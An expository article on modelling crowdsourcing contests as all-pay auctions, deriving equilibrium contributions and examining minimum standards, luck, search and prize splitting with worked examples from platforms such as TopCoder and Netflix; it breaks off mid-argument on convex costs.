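# All-pay auctions for crowdsourcing: how prizes and private information shape contributions

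## How a crowdsourcing contest works as an all-pay auction

In a crowdsourcing contest, a sponsor posts a task and a prize on an online platform, anyone may submit a solution, and the sponsor pays whoever submits the best one. Segev (2020), in *Crowdsourcing contests*, gives logo design and programming as typical tasks. If ten designers each spend a few days on a logo for a new bakery, the bakery pays only one of them, and the other nine cannot recover the time they spent.

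Real contests are often more lopsided than this. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) sampled 122 winner-take-all logo contests from a popular platform. The average contest ran for eight days, offered $250 and attracted 96 designs from 33 designers, so the prize averaged less than $8 per designer.

Economists already had a model for this kind of situation, the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their own bid and the highest bidder wins the item. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) applied it to crowdsourcing platforms. The prize takes the place of the item for sale, and the contribution, written b, takes the place of the bid. The contribution is the quality or quantity of what a contestant submits. Because contestants do the work before the sponsor chooses, they spend the effort whether they win or lose, just as bidders in an all-pay auction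 pay their bids. The contestant's skill, written v, takes the place of the bidder's valuation of the item. A line of algebra shows why skill can stand in for valuation.

### Why skill plays the part of valuation

Set the value of the prize to 1. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, treat skill as a rate of work: a contestant who puts in effort e at rate v produces a contribution b = v·e. A contribution of b therefore costs b/v in effort, and the more skilled the contestant, the cheaper it is. The winner's payoff is the prize minus b/v, and a loser's payoff is just −b/v. If x is the chance of winning, the expected payoff is

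x − b/v.

Now multiply by v:

v·x − b.

This is exactly the payoff of a bidder who values an item at v, wins it with probability x, and pays b whether or not they win. Contestants cannot change their skill during the contest, so v is a constant for them, and multiplying by a positive constant rescales the payoff without changing which b is best. Any result about bidding in the auction therefore also applies to work in the contest.

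*On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Yoon, 2014) lets contestants differ privately in both how much they value the prize and how costly they find the work, and shows that only the ratio of the two matters. A student who values $250 twice as much as a professional does, but finds each unit of quality twice as costly to produce, will submit work of the same quality as the professional. Models based on private cost, private skill or private valuation are therefore equivalent. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) uses a private ability that affects the cost of effort. Current work still does this. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each contestant a payoff equal to the prize minus the ratio of cost to ability. In these models, raising the prize from 1 to P multiplies every equilibrium contribution by P.

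### What contestants know about each other

Under complete information, all contestants know each other's skill. The review article *Contest Theory* says this is a fair description of the programming platform TopCoder, where a registration phase reveals who is taking part before the work begins. If one of two equally skilled contestants plans a contribution of 0.3, the other does best by contributing slightly more, and the first then wants to exceed that. This continues until the effort required would offset the full value of the prize. At that point one contestant prefers to do nothing, and the other, now unopposed, wants to cut back to almost nothing. No pair of fixed contributions is therefore an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no contestant gains by deviating alone). Equilibria exist only if contestants randomize, and in general there is a continuum of them.

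On most open platforms, contestants know far less. Under incomplete information, each contestant knows their own skill but only the distribution of the others' skills. Let F(z) be the probability that a randomly chosen contestant has skill below z, and let f be its density. There are n contestants, their skills are independent draws from F, and all of this is common knowledge. A strategy is now a rule that assigns a contribution to every skill a contestant might have, rather than a single number. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules in which no contestant, knowing their own skill v and averaging over the others' possible skills, can do better by departing from their rule.

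The model assumes that a contestant, such as a freelance designer, knows F and optimizes against it. Hartline (2013), in the textbook chapter *Equilibrium*, concedes that this assumption is questionable but defends it as a stand-in for learning, since players who have played the game many times come to know roughly what competition they face. That defense is reasonable for people who enter contests every week, but weaker for someone entering their first.

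### Deriving the equilibrium contribution

When skills are drawn from a common distribution, the contest has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all contestants follow the same rule b(v). We can find it by assuming that all contestants but one follow an increasing rule b(·) with b(0) = 0, and working out which rule makes it optimal for the remaining contestant to follow it too.

Let this contestant have skill v. Choosing a contribution amounts to choosing whom to imitate: she can submit b(z), the contribution of someone with skill z, for any z she likes. (Going above what the most skilled possible contestant would submit is pointless, since that contribution already wins for certain.) Because the rule is increasing, b(z) beats a rival exactly when the rival's skill is below z. All n−1 rivals fall below z with probability F(z)ⁿ⁻¹. Her payoff, in the multiplied form, is

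v·F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ − b(z).

Differentiate with respect to z. A small step up in z raises the chance of winning by (n−1)F(z)ⁿ⁻²f(z), which is worth v times that much to her, and costs b′(z). In equilibrium she must want to imitate nobody but herself, so the gain and the cost have to balance at z = v:

b′(v) = v·(n−1)F(v)ⁿ⁻²f(v).

The right-hand side is v times the derivative of F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating from 0 up to v, by parts, gives the formula on which nearly everything else in the subject rests:

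b(v) = v·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

A zero derivative could mark a minimum instead of a maximum. Substituting the solution back in shows that the slope of her payoff at any z is (v − z) times the derivative of F(z)ⁿ⁻¹. This slope is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above it, so choosing z = v, her true value, gives her the highest payoff of any z.

The first term, v·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, is the prize's value to the contestant multiplied by her chance of winning it. If she contributed that much, she would break even on average. The integral is how much less than that she contributes, so it is also her expected profit. She can contribute less because nobody else knows exactly how good she is.

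### Checking the formula with revenue equivalence

The revenue equivalence theorem, which covers auctions in general, gives the same answer. If two auctions always award the item to the same bidder, and a bidder with a valuation of zero pays nothing in either, then a bidder with any given valuation pays the same amount on average in both, even if the auctions differ in who pays and when. The seller's expected revenue is therefore the same too.

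This follows from the imitation argument above. A bidder with valuation v could copy someone with a slightly lower valuation, which would slightly reduce both her chance of winning and her expected payment. In equilibrium, the saving must equal v times the lost chance, or she would gain by copying. This determines how much the expected payment rises with each small step up in valuation. Adding up these steps from zero gives the expected payment at every valuation, and the sum does not depend on the auction's payment rules. Hartline notes that the proof does not even assume that only the winner pays.

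We can compare the all-pay auction with a second-price auction, which is easier to analyze. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Everyone does best by bidding their true valuation, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price she pays. A bidder with valuation v wins with probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ and, when she wins, pays the highest rival valuation. Counting a loss as a payment of zero, her average payment is the integral from 0 to v of z times the density of the highest rival valuation. Integrating by parts gives v·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz. In the all-pay auction, a bidder always pays her bid, so her average payment is her bid, and the two derivations agree. Chawla and colleagues derive the contest's equilibrium this way.

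The seller in a second-price auction receives the second-highest valuation. By revenue equivalence, the expected sum of all contributions in a winner-take-all contest therefore equals the expected skill of the second most skilled contestant.

### Two contestants against ten

The simplest distribution makes skill uniform between 0 and 1, so that F(v) = v. A skill of 0.75 then means being better than three quarters of the people who might enter. The formula becomes vⁿ − vⁿ/n, or

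b(v) = ((n−1)/n)·vⁿ.

With two contestants, a contestant with skill v should contribute v²/2. For example, a contestant with skill 0.6 should contribute 0.18, which beats any rival with skill below 0.6 and gives her an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18. If she contributes only 0.08, she beats only rivals with skill below 0.4, and her expected payoff drops to 0.16. If she contributes 0.32, she beats rivals with skill below 0.8, but her expected payoff is again 0.16.

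With ten contestants, the rule is 0.9·v¹⁰. The table compares the two rules. Its last two columns show the cost of the effort, b/v, behind each contribution when the prize is $250.

| Skill v | Contribution, n = 2 | Contribution, n = 10 | Effort for $250, n = 2 | Effort for $250, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0009 | $62.50 | $0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.051 | $93.75 | $16.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.314 | $112.50 | $87.17 |
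| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.900 | $125.00 | $225.00 |

A contestant of middling skill (v = 0.5) who would put $62.50 worth of work into a two-person contest puts in only 44 cents' worth when there are ten contestants. She must beat every rival to win, so each extra rival multiplies her chance of winning by v. Against nine rivals, her chance is 0.5 to the ninth power, or one in 512, while a contestant with skill 0.99 still wins 91 percent of the time. A contestant with skill 1 puts in more work in the larger contest, because the best of nine rivals has an expected skill of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a single rival.

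Contestants with a skill below about 0.93 work less in the field of ten than in the field of two, and only the few above that level work more. The expected total effort still rises, from 1/3 to 9/11, because a larger field is more likely to include someone very skilled.

In the model, everyone with positive skill makes at least some effort, because entering requires nothing beyond the work itself. If reading the brief carried even a small fixed cost, the 44-cent contestant would stay away. Gross found that heavy competition similarly drove logo designers to stop investing in the contest altogether. This evidence supports the direction of the effect more than the formula, because designers on that platform could see how the sponsor had rated the field while the contest was still running. They were reacting to information about their actual rivals, whereas contestants in the model know only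 F.

### What the sponsor wants

Sponsors can have different objectives. A city that pays residents to record street noise with their phones has the total objective, which is to maximize the expected sum of all contributions, E[b(v₁) + … + b(vₙ)]. Every reading fills in part of the map, whether or not the resident who recorded it wins a prize. A bakery that needs a logo will use only the best one submitted, so it has the best-entry objective, which is to maximize the expected quality of the single best contribution, E[max b(vᵢ)]. Since b is increasing, E[max b(vᵢ)] is the expected contribution of the most skilled contestant.

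Auction theory developed around total revenue because an auctioneer keeps all the money that comes in. As Chawla and colleagues point out, the total and the largest payment are the same in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays. In a contest, the losers also contribute work, which a sponsor who wants only the best entry throws away. Results about maximizing revenue therefore apply directly to a sponsor who values the total of all entries, but not to one who values only the best. Even for the second sponsor the waste is limited, because the best entry in a winner-take-all contest accounts, in expectation, for at least half of the total.

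### What the basic model assumes

One step of the derivation requires all contestants to draw their skill from the same distribution F. Because they also follow the same rule, the more skilled of any two contestants contributes more, so the chance of winning simplifies to F(z)ⁿ⁻¹. This step fails if one contestant is a known professional and the rest are amateurs. *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2018) shows that an equilibrium with contributions rising in skill still exists, but in general it has no closed formula.

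In the model, cost is linear, so twice the contribution takes twice the effort. Liu and colleagues note that this is the usual assumption, partly because it is literally true of auctions, where bidders pay in money. It is less obviously true of design work, in which the last improvements may take longer than the first draft. The equilibrium is easy to adapt to nonlinear costs. If a contribution b costs c(b)/v, Yoon's version of the derivation replaces b(v) with c(b(v)), and inverting c gives the contribution. The best number of prizes, however, can depend on the shape of the cost function. Moldovanu and Sela, whose sponsor wants to maximize total contributions, found that a single prize is best when cost is linear or concave, but that several prizes may be better when it is convex, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last.

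In the model, luck also plays no part. The highest contribution always wins, which *Contest Theory* calls perfect discrimination. In practice, taste and error also affect who wins. In roughly two thirds of the contests that Gross sampled, the winning design had the contest's highest star rating from the sponsor. Luck doesn't explain all of the remaining third, since about a quarter of winning designs had never been rated, but it would be hard to argue that these sponsors simply ranked the entries by quality and paid the top one.

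Contestants in the model are also risk-neutral, so they value a one-in-ten chance of $250 the same as a certain $25. Someone who lives on contest winnings may well prefer the certain $25, and revenue equivalence no longer holds when bidders dislike risk.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows n, the number of contestants. On Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, participants can see how many others have registered, but those others may not all submit. Where entries keep arriving until the deadline, a contestant has to guess n, and the guess matters a good deal because n appears in the exponent. In the uniform example, a designer with skill 0.75 does about $94 worth of work for the $250 prize if she expects one rival, and about $17 worth if she expects nine.

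## A minimum standard set for the best entry or for the total

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that improved its film recommendations by 10 percent. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) count 5,169 individuals and teams that entered. The 10 percent rule is a minimum standard, a quality below which the sponsor pays no prize.

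Chawla and colleagues, who cite the Netflix rule as an example, work out how high such a standard should be (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2019; in circulation since 2011). They find that a sponsor who wants the best single entry should set a higher standard than one who wants the largest total.

### The best entry is worth at least half the total

In a winner-take-all contest, the best entry accounts for at least half of the expected total, with or without a minimum standard.

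The proof uses revenue equivalence, which implies that a contestant with skill v contributes what she would pay on average in a second-price auction. Her contribution is therefore b(v) = g(v)·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ is her chance of winning and g(v) is her average payment when she wins. A more skilled winner has, on average, a more skilled runner-up, so g never falls as v rises.

The expected total is n∫ b(v)f(v) dv. For the best entry, a contribution counts only if it comes from the most skilled contestant, so its expected value is n∫ b(v)F(v)ⁿ⁻¹f(v) dv. The losers supply the difference. Subtracting their expected contributions from the winner's, and writing t for F(v), gives

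best − rest = n ∫₀¹ g · tⁿ⁻¹(2tⁿ⁻¹ − 1) dt.

Without g, the integral is 2/(2n−1) − 1/n = 1/(n(2n−1)), which is positive. The integrand changes sign only once, from negative to positive, as t increases. Including g gives the positive part at least as much weight as the negative part, so the integral stays positive. The best entry is therefore worth at least half the total.

When skills are uniformly distributed, the total with n contestants is (n−1)/(n+1) and the best entry is (n−1)/(2n), so the best entry's share of the total is (n+1)/(2n). That share is 75 percent with two contestants and 55 percent with ten. It approaches 50 percent as the field grows, so no general guarantee can be higher than 50 percent.

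### Running a contest instead of hiring one person

A sponsor could avoid wasting the losers' work by asking people to promise a quality, hiring whoever promises the most and holding that person to the promise. This is a first-price auction, and by revenue equivalence the person hired delivers, on average, as much as all the contestants together would have contributed in a contest with the same minimum standard. The best entry in that contest is therefore, on average, at least half as good as what the hired person would deliver.

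Chawla and colleagues also compare the contest with the best possible hiring auction. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson showed that for a large class of skill distributions, which he called regular, this ideal auction takes the highest bid above a reserve. For those distributions, a contest with a suitable minimum standard produces a best entry worth at least half of what the ideal auction would deliver. For other distributions, an auction with a single reserve may achieve only half of the ideal, and the contest's guarantee falls to a quarter because the two losses multiply. No contest can improve on the guarantee of half for regular distributions, because with many contestants and uniform skills, the ideal auction delivers close to 1 and even the best contest only about 1/2.

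The comparison somewhat favors hiring, because it assumes that a contract can specify the quality and a court can enforce it. That may be reasonable for software that has to pass a test, but a bakery would struggle to specify how good its logo must be. It can more easily choose one from 96 logos.

### Two virtual values, two standards

Both standards come from the same trade-off. Suppose the rules give a contestant with skill z a chance x(z) of winning. Her contribution is then

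b(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

If the sponsor raises the chance of winning at skill z, contestants with that skill contribute more, by z for each unit of extra chance. But more skilled contestants contribute less, because imitating a contestant with skill z is now a more attractive alternative to working hard.

For the total, the gain applies to the density f(z) of contestants at skill z and the loss to the fraction 1 − F(z) above it. Dividing the net gain by f(z) gives Myerson's virtual value:

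φ(z) = z − (1 − F(z))/f(z).

For the best entry, the sponsor should count a change only when it affects the contestant who turns out to be best. A contestant with skill z is best with probability F(z)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a particular contestant is both above z and best is (1 − F(z)ⁿ)/n, because someone is above z with probability 1 − F(z)ⁿ and each of the n contestants is equally likely to lead. Chawla and colleagues' virtual value for the best entry is therefore

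ψₙ(z) = z·F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − F(z)ⁿ)/(n·f(z)).

The expected best entry equals the expected virtual value ψₙ of whoever gets the prize. So the sponsor does best by giving the prize to the contestant with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative. When ψₙ rises with skill, that contestant is also the most skilled, so the best contest is winner-take-all with one minimum standard.

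The standard depends on the skill r at which the virtual value is zero. A contestant with that skill wins only if all her rivals are less skilled, so the most she will contribute is r·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the standard at that amount keeps out everyone less skilled. ψₙ divided by F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than φ, so when both virtual values rise with skill, the standard for the best entry is at least as high as the standard for the total.

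### The standards for two and for ten contestants

With uniform skills, φ(z) = 2z − 1 is zero at a skill of 1/2 however many people compete, so the standard for the total is (1/2)ⁿ. For the best entry, ψₙ(z) = zⁿ − (1 − zⁿ)/n is zero when zⁿ = 1/(n+1), so the standard is 1/(n+1).

With two contestants, a sponsor who wants to maximize the total sets a minimum standard of 1/4, while one who wants the best entry sets it at 1/3. A contestant with skill v contributes v²/2 without a standard, and those who still enter under one add half the standard to that amount. A contestant with skill 0.6 therefore raises her contribution from 0.18 to 0.305 under the lower standard and to 0.347 under the higher one. A contestant with skill 0.4, who would have contributed 0.08, drops out under either.

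| Contestants | Minimum standard | Lowest skill that enters | Expected total | Expected best entry | Chance nobody qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 (for the total) | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.328 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/3 (for the best entry) | 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0.8182 | 0.4500 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/1024 (for the total) | 0.500 | 0.8183 | 0.4501 | 0.1% |
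| 10 | 1/11 (for the best entry) | 0.787 | 0.7790 | 0.4545 | 9.1% |

With two contestants, a minimum standard raises the best entry by about a third, and it makes only a tiny difference whether the standard is set for the best entry or for the total. With ten contestants, competition already provides most of the improvement that a standard brings with two. The standard set for the best entry then raises the best entry by only 1 percent, lowers the total by about 5 percent, and leaves the sponsor with nothing in one of every eleven contests.

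These expectations already count an empty contest as a quality of zero. A firm that needs a logo by Friday may consider an empty contest much worse than that. With ten contestants, such a firm would be sensible to give up the 1 percent gain and set no standard.

In the uniform model, the best-entry standard adds 1/(2n(n+1)) to the expected best entry. With 5,169 contestants that is less than one ten-millionth, so under this model Netflix had almost no reason to use a standard to make people work harder. A simpler reason for the 10 percent rule is that Netflix would presumably not have wanted to pay $1 million for a 1 percent improvement. Chawla and colleagues exclude this consideration by treating the purse as fixed and putting no value on keeping it. A sponsor who values unspent prize money should set a higher standard than ψₙ implies.

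The skill cutoff and the minimum standard also depend on how skills are distributed. If two contestants draw their skills from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, a sponsor who wants the best single entry should exclude skills below 1.21 by requiring a contribution of at least 0.85. For a sponsor who wants the largest total, Myerson's virtual value gives a cutoff of 1 and a standard of about 0.63.

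### Ironing and forbidden entries

For some distributions, ψₙ falls over part of the range, so a less skilled contestant there has a higher virtual value than a more skilled one. The sponsor would then like to favor the less skilled contestant, but no contest can do that, because the more skilled one could submit the same entry. The best the sponsor can do is treat everyone in that range as tied. This is called ironing, because it replaces the uneven part of the virtual value with a flat one.

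To put this into practice, the sponsor forbids certain ranges of quality. An entry inside a forbidden range counts as the nearest allowed quality below it, and contestants who tie for the best entry share the prize equally. In Chawla and colleagues' example, each of two contestants has a skill between 1 and 2 with probability 3/4 and between 2 and 3 with probability 1/4. Contestants with skills between 1.918 and 2.167 should tie. The sponsor therefore forbids qualities from 1.10 to 1.31, except for 1.199 itself, so an entry of 1.25 counts as 1.199. Contestants who should tie all submit exactly 1.199, and more skilled contestants have to reach 1.31 to beat them.

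Such a rule would be hard to explain to a logo designer, and many sponsors would not need it. Chawla and colleagues prove that a single standard is enough whenever the hazard rate f/(1−F) never falls as skill rises, as in uniform, normal and exponential distributions. Their result covers all rules that treat contestants alike and depend on the qualities submitted. Rules that favor one of two identical contestants can do very slightly better.

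### A sponsor who does not know the distribution

The sponsor needs to know the distribution F to calculate either standard. A sponsor running a first contest probably doesn't know it, and a standard set too high could deter everyone from entering. The safe choice is to set no standard, and Chawla and colleagues bound how much the sponsor can lose by doing so when F is regular.

The proof uses a theorem that the economists Bulow and Klemperer published in 1996. It shows that a plain auction, one without a reserve, earns at least as much with n bidders as the optimal auction earns with n−1. Dropping one of n interchangeable bidders lowers the optimal auction's revenue by at most 1/n, so the plain auction earns at least (n−1)/n of what the optimal auction earns with all n bidders. The best entry in a contest with no minimum standard is worth at least half of the plain auction's revenue. The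 optimal auction therefore delivers at most 2n/(n−1) times as much as that entry.

This bound is 4 with two contestants and 2.22 with ten. With uniform skills, the true ratios are lower, at 1.67 and 1.82. Most of the loss in a large field comes from the losers' wasted work, which would occur even if the sponsor knew F exactly. Advertising the contest more widely is therefore probably a better use of a sponsor's time than estimating the distribution of skill.

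### When quality depends partly on luck

The basic model leaves out luck. When luck matters, even a field of equally skilled people can be worth enlarging.

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of project. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory, quality depends on expertise and effort, much as in the basic model. In an ideation project, such as designing a logo, quality depends on effort and on the sponsor's taste, which contestants cannot predict. In a trial-and-error project, contestants run experiments and submit their best result.

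In all three, each contestant works less when more people compete. Earlier economists had concluded from this that a sponsor should limit the number of contestants, perhaps to two. Terwiesch and Xu show that this advice can be wrong for a sponsor who wants the best entry.

The two forces are clearest in their ideation model. Effort e adds θ·ln e to an entry's quality, where θ measures the return to effort. In equilibrium, each person's effort is proportional to (n−1)/n², where n is the number of contestants. Going from two contestants to ten therefore cuts each person's effort by 64 percent, which lowers the quality of every entry by 1.02θ. But the sponsor now picks the best of ten random draws instead of two. The best of n draws exceeds an average draw by μ·ln n, where μ measures how widely luck varies, so the larger field adds 1.61μ. If θ and μ are equal, ten contestants produce a better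 winning entry than two. If luck varied so little that the lost effort outweighed this gain, ten contestants could not all break even, and some would stay away.

Terwiesch and Xu prove that open entry is always best for this sponsor in ideation and trial-and-error projects. In expertise-based projects, open entry is best if expertise varies enough compared with the return to effort. They also find that a sponsor who cares about the average entry should not leave entry open in any of the three project types. This finding does not carry over directly to a sponsor who cares about the total, because an extra noise reading can lower the average quality of a city's map data while still adding to the map.

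Luck also increases the loss from a minimum standard, because some of the people it discourages would have produced the best entry by chance. ψₙ omits this additional loss because the most skilled contestant always wins in Chawla and colleagues' model.

Boudreau and colleagues tested these ideas on 9,661 contests at TopCoder, a programming platform. TopCoder gave the same problems to several virtual rooms of up to 20 programmers, who competed for 75 minutes, mainly against others in their own room. The contests covered only 645 problems, so the researchers could compare how rooms of different sizes did on the same problem. They measured how uncertain a problem's solution was by counting the fields of knowledge, such as graph theory or geometry, that the problem drew on.

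Adding competitors lowered scores throughout the distribution, as incentive theory predicts, but the best score fell less than the rest. On problems that combined several fields, additional rivals raised the best score. They also discouraged effort less on those problems, a result that Terwiesch and Xu's model does not clearly predict. The evidence is unusually good for this subject because TopCoder randomly assigned programmers to rooms from 2004 on. But it provides little information about contests with thousands of competitors, and the programmers were also competing for public ratings that could help them get jobs.

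### When contestants search for a solution

In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error project, contestants decide in advance how many experiments to run. With n contestants, they together spend (n−1)/n of the prize on experiments, which is half the prize with two contestants and 90 percent with ten. The total number of experiments therefore rises with the number of contestants, and the sponsor doesn't care who runs them.

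The result changes if contestants can see the quality of each attempt before deciding whether to continue. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), each contestant pays c for every draw from a distribution of qualities, stops whenever she likes and submits what she has found. The best submission wins a prize P. With no limit on the number of draws, each of n contestants stops at the first draw in the top nc/P of the distribution. If the prize is $250 and each draw costs $5, two contestants each hold out for the top 4 percent and need 25 draws on average, while ten contestants each settle for the top 20 percent and need five. In both cases, the contestants make an average of 50 draws in total and spend $250, which equals the prize.

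Two contestants already spend the full value of the prize, so adding more makes everyone less selective without increasing total search. On average, the best of two submissions is 1.33 percentage points below the top of the distribution, while the best of ten is 1.82 points below. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that two contestants are best for any distribution when the sponsor also chooses the prize optimally.

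A deadline can reverse this. If contestants can make only a few draws, they cannot spend the whole prize on searching, so they keep some expected profit. An additional rival then makes a mediocre draw less likely to win, so contestants may try again. Suppose each person may make two draws, keeps the better one and pays 1 percent of the prize per draw. With one rival, a contestant stops after her first draw if it is in the top 10.3 percent. With two rivals, she stops only if it is in the top 7.6 percent. As more rivals join, the chance of winning eventually falls so low that contestants become less selective again. An influential 1995 paper by Curtis Taylor had claimed that extra contestants always lower the standard at which contestants stop. Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace the mistake to a missing term in a derivative.

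When draws are limited, large fields are best if the distribution has a heavy tail, so that a few solutions are far better than all the others. One suggested example is the race for COVID-19 vaccines, in which time was short, the difference between success and failure was enormous, and dozens of candidates were funded in parallel.

Sometimes a solution either exists or doesn't, as when a company pays for reports of a security flaw. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, show that inviting more people to search can make success less likely. Suppose the company offers a $1,000 prize for finding a flaw, anyone who looks will find it, and looking costs each person a private amount between $800 and $900, with every amount equally likely. One person invited alone will look. If the company invites two people and both find the flaw, a draw decides who gets the prize. In the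 symmetric equilibrium, each therefore looks only if her cost is below $833, which happens a third of the time. The chance that someone finds the flaw drops from 100 percent to 56 percent.

### How many people should do the work

Cavallo and Jain (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests*, look for the outcome that maximizes the value of the best entry minus everyone's effort, because the losers' effort is a loss to society whether or not the sponsor pays for it. If quality were certain, only one person should do the job, since anyone else's effort would be wasted. Several people should work at once only if quality is uncertain and a deadline prevents the sponsor from trying them one at a time.

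Suppose full effort costs $1,000 and produces an entry worth anything between $0 and $8,000, with every value equally likely. The expected surplus is $3,000 with one worker, $3,333 with two and $3,000 with three, so it is best to have two people work. In general, the best number of workers is the largest m for which m(m+1) is no more than the highest possible value divided by the cost of full effort. Even if an entry could be worth up to 100 times the cost of full effort, the best number would be only nine.

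To get this outcome when everyone has the same known skill, Cavallo and Jain propose paying every worker. Each receives the cost of her effort minus the amount by which she is expected to improve the best entry, and the winner also gets the actual gap between her entry and the second best. If the two entries are worth $3,000 and $5,000, the winner receives $1,667 and the loser pays $333. On average, each worker breaks even. They also prove that when skill is private, no payment scheme can always be efficient while also balancing its budget, giving people reason to follow its instructions and leaving no one expecting a loss. Such a scheme is possible if workers commit to taking part before they learn how good they are at the task.

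Few designers would enter a contest in which they might have to pay, but an ordinary prize often works just as well. Cavallo and Jain's *Winner-Take-All Crowdsourcing Contests with Stochastic Production* (2013) shows that, in the same example, a single $2,000 prize leads exactly two people to work at full effort and everyone else to stay out. An ordinary prize fails when the efficient number of workers is one, because someone who faced no competition would cut her effort and still win. When the efficient number is three or more, there is also an equilibrium with one worker too few.

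Even when the efficient equilibrium exists, 50 identical designers have no obvious way to decide which two of them should work. Cavallo and Jain concede that reaching this equilibrium would take considerable coordination, which a platform could provide by choosing the two itself.

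## Splitting the purse among several winners

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organizers of a competition should divide £100 between first and second place. He proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela point out that he never stated what the organizers wanted to achieve, so his answer was somewhat arbitrary.

In TopCoder's contests to design and develop software for clients, the winner received the advertised prize and the runner-up received half as much. Three reviewers scored each submission out of 100, and a prizewinner needed at least 75. Archak (2010), in *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk*, analyzed 3,688 of these contests, held between 2003 and 2009. The median first prize for a design was $750, with $375 for second place. Because the two-to-one ratio never varied, nobody can tell from these records whether a single prize would have produced better software,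 but the all-pay model gives a prediction.

### Equilibrium with rank prizes

Rank prizes are amounts fixed in advance for first place, second place and so on. Let W(t) be the expected prize of a contestant who submits what someone with skill t would submit. In the imitation argument that gave the winner-take-all formula, W(t) takes the place of F(t)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance of winning. The equilibrium condition becomes b′(v) = v·W′(v), and therefore

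b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ t dW(t).

Suppose the purse is 1 and three contestants have skills drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Someone with skill t comes first with probability t² and second with probability 2t(1−t). Under winner-take-all, W(t) = t². Under TopCoder's rule, W(t) = (2/3)t² + (1/3)·2t(1−t), which simplifies to 2t/3. A contestant with skill v therefore contributes 2v³/3 under winner-take-all and v²/3 under the split.

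| Skill v | Winner-take-all | Two thirds and one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Contestants with skill below 1/2 work harder under the split, because they have a better chance of coming second than first. Those with skill above 1/2 work less. A contestant with skill 1 is certain to win, but she has less to lose by easing off, since she would still collect a third of the purse if one rival overtook her.

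The split lowers the expected total quality of the entries from 1/2 to 1/3 and the expected quality of the best entry from 1/3 to 1/5. On average, the more skilled half of the population cuts its work by 17 times as much as the less skilled half adds. The split doesn't improve even the worst of the three entries, which has an expected quality of 1/30 under both rules.

With only two contestants, a second prize reduces contributions even more. The loser collects it whatever she submits, so the two compete only for the difference between the prizes. If TopCoder's $1,125 purse is split into prizes of $750 and $375, that difference is $375, and each contestant contributes a third of what she would for a single prize of $1,125. This case matters because the median number of submissions to TopCoder's design contests was two. TopCoder's second prize still gave contestants some incentive, because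 a runner-up had to reach the minimum score of 75 to collect it.

### Why one prize is best when cost is linear

Moldovanu and Sela showed that a single prize maximizes total effort when costs are linear or concave, for any distribution of skill and any number of contestants. Yoon later showed that most of their results follow more simply from the all-pay auction. For linear costs, revenue equivalence is enough.

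Suppose the sponsor divides the purse equally among the top j contestants. By revenue equivalence, the expected total contribution equals the expected revenue from auctioning j equal shares of the purse, where the j highest bidders each win one share and pay the highest losing bid. Everyone bids their true valuation in that auction, so the total payment equals the skill of the contestant ranked j+1. The expected total contribution is therefore the expected second-highest skill with one prize and the expected third-highest with two equal prizes, and it falls with each further equal prize.

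Other rank prizes are mixtures of these equal divisions, as Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2021) show in *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives*. TopCoder's rule gives contestants the same expected prizes as a lottery that pays the winner everything with probability 1/3 and halves the purse between the top two with probability 2/3. With three uniform skills, the second-highest averages 1/2 and the third-highest 1/4. The total is then (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/3, as before. A mixture cannot do better than its best ingredient, so the whole purse should go to first place. (A prize for last place is simply wasted, because a contestant can get it without doing any work.)

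Chawla and colleagues proved that winner-take-all is also the best way to divide prizes by rank for a sponsor who wants the best entry, again for any distribution of skill when costs are linear. They gave TopCoder's split as an example of a rule that is suboptimal for this goal.

### When each improvement costs more than the last

A programmer may need a day to write software that works and another week to remove the last few errors. With convex costs like these, a second prize may raise the total quality of the submissions, because the people it encourages can improve their work with little effort, while the people it discourages were putting a lot of effort into their last bit of quality.

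Moldovanu and Sela give an exact condition for this. Let A(v) be the equilibrium contribution under linear cost when first place takes the whole purse, and let B(v) be what the same formula gives if second place takes it all. Let g be the inverse of the cost function, so that it converts effort into quality. If the sponsor moves a little money from first to second place, a contestant with skill v changes her contribution in proportion to

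(B(v) − A(v))·g′(A(v)).

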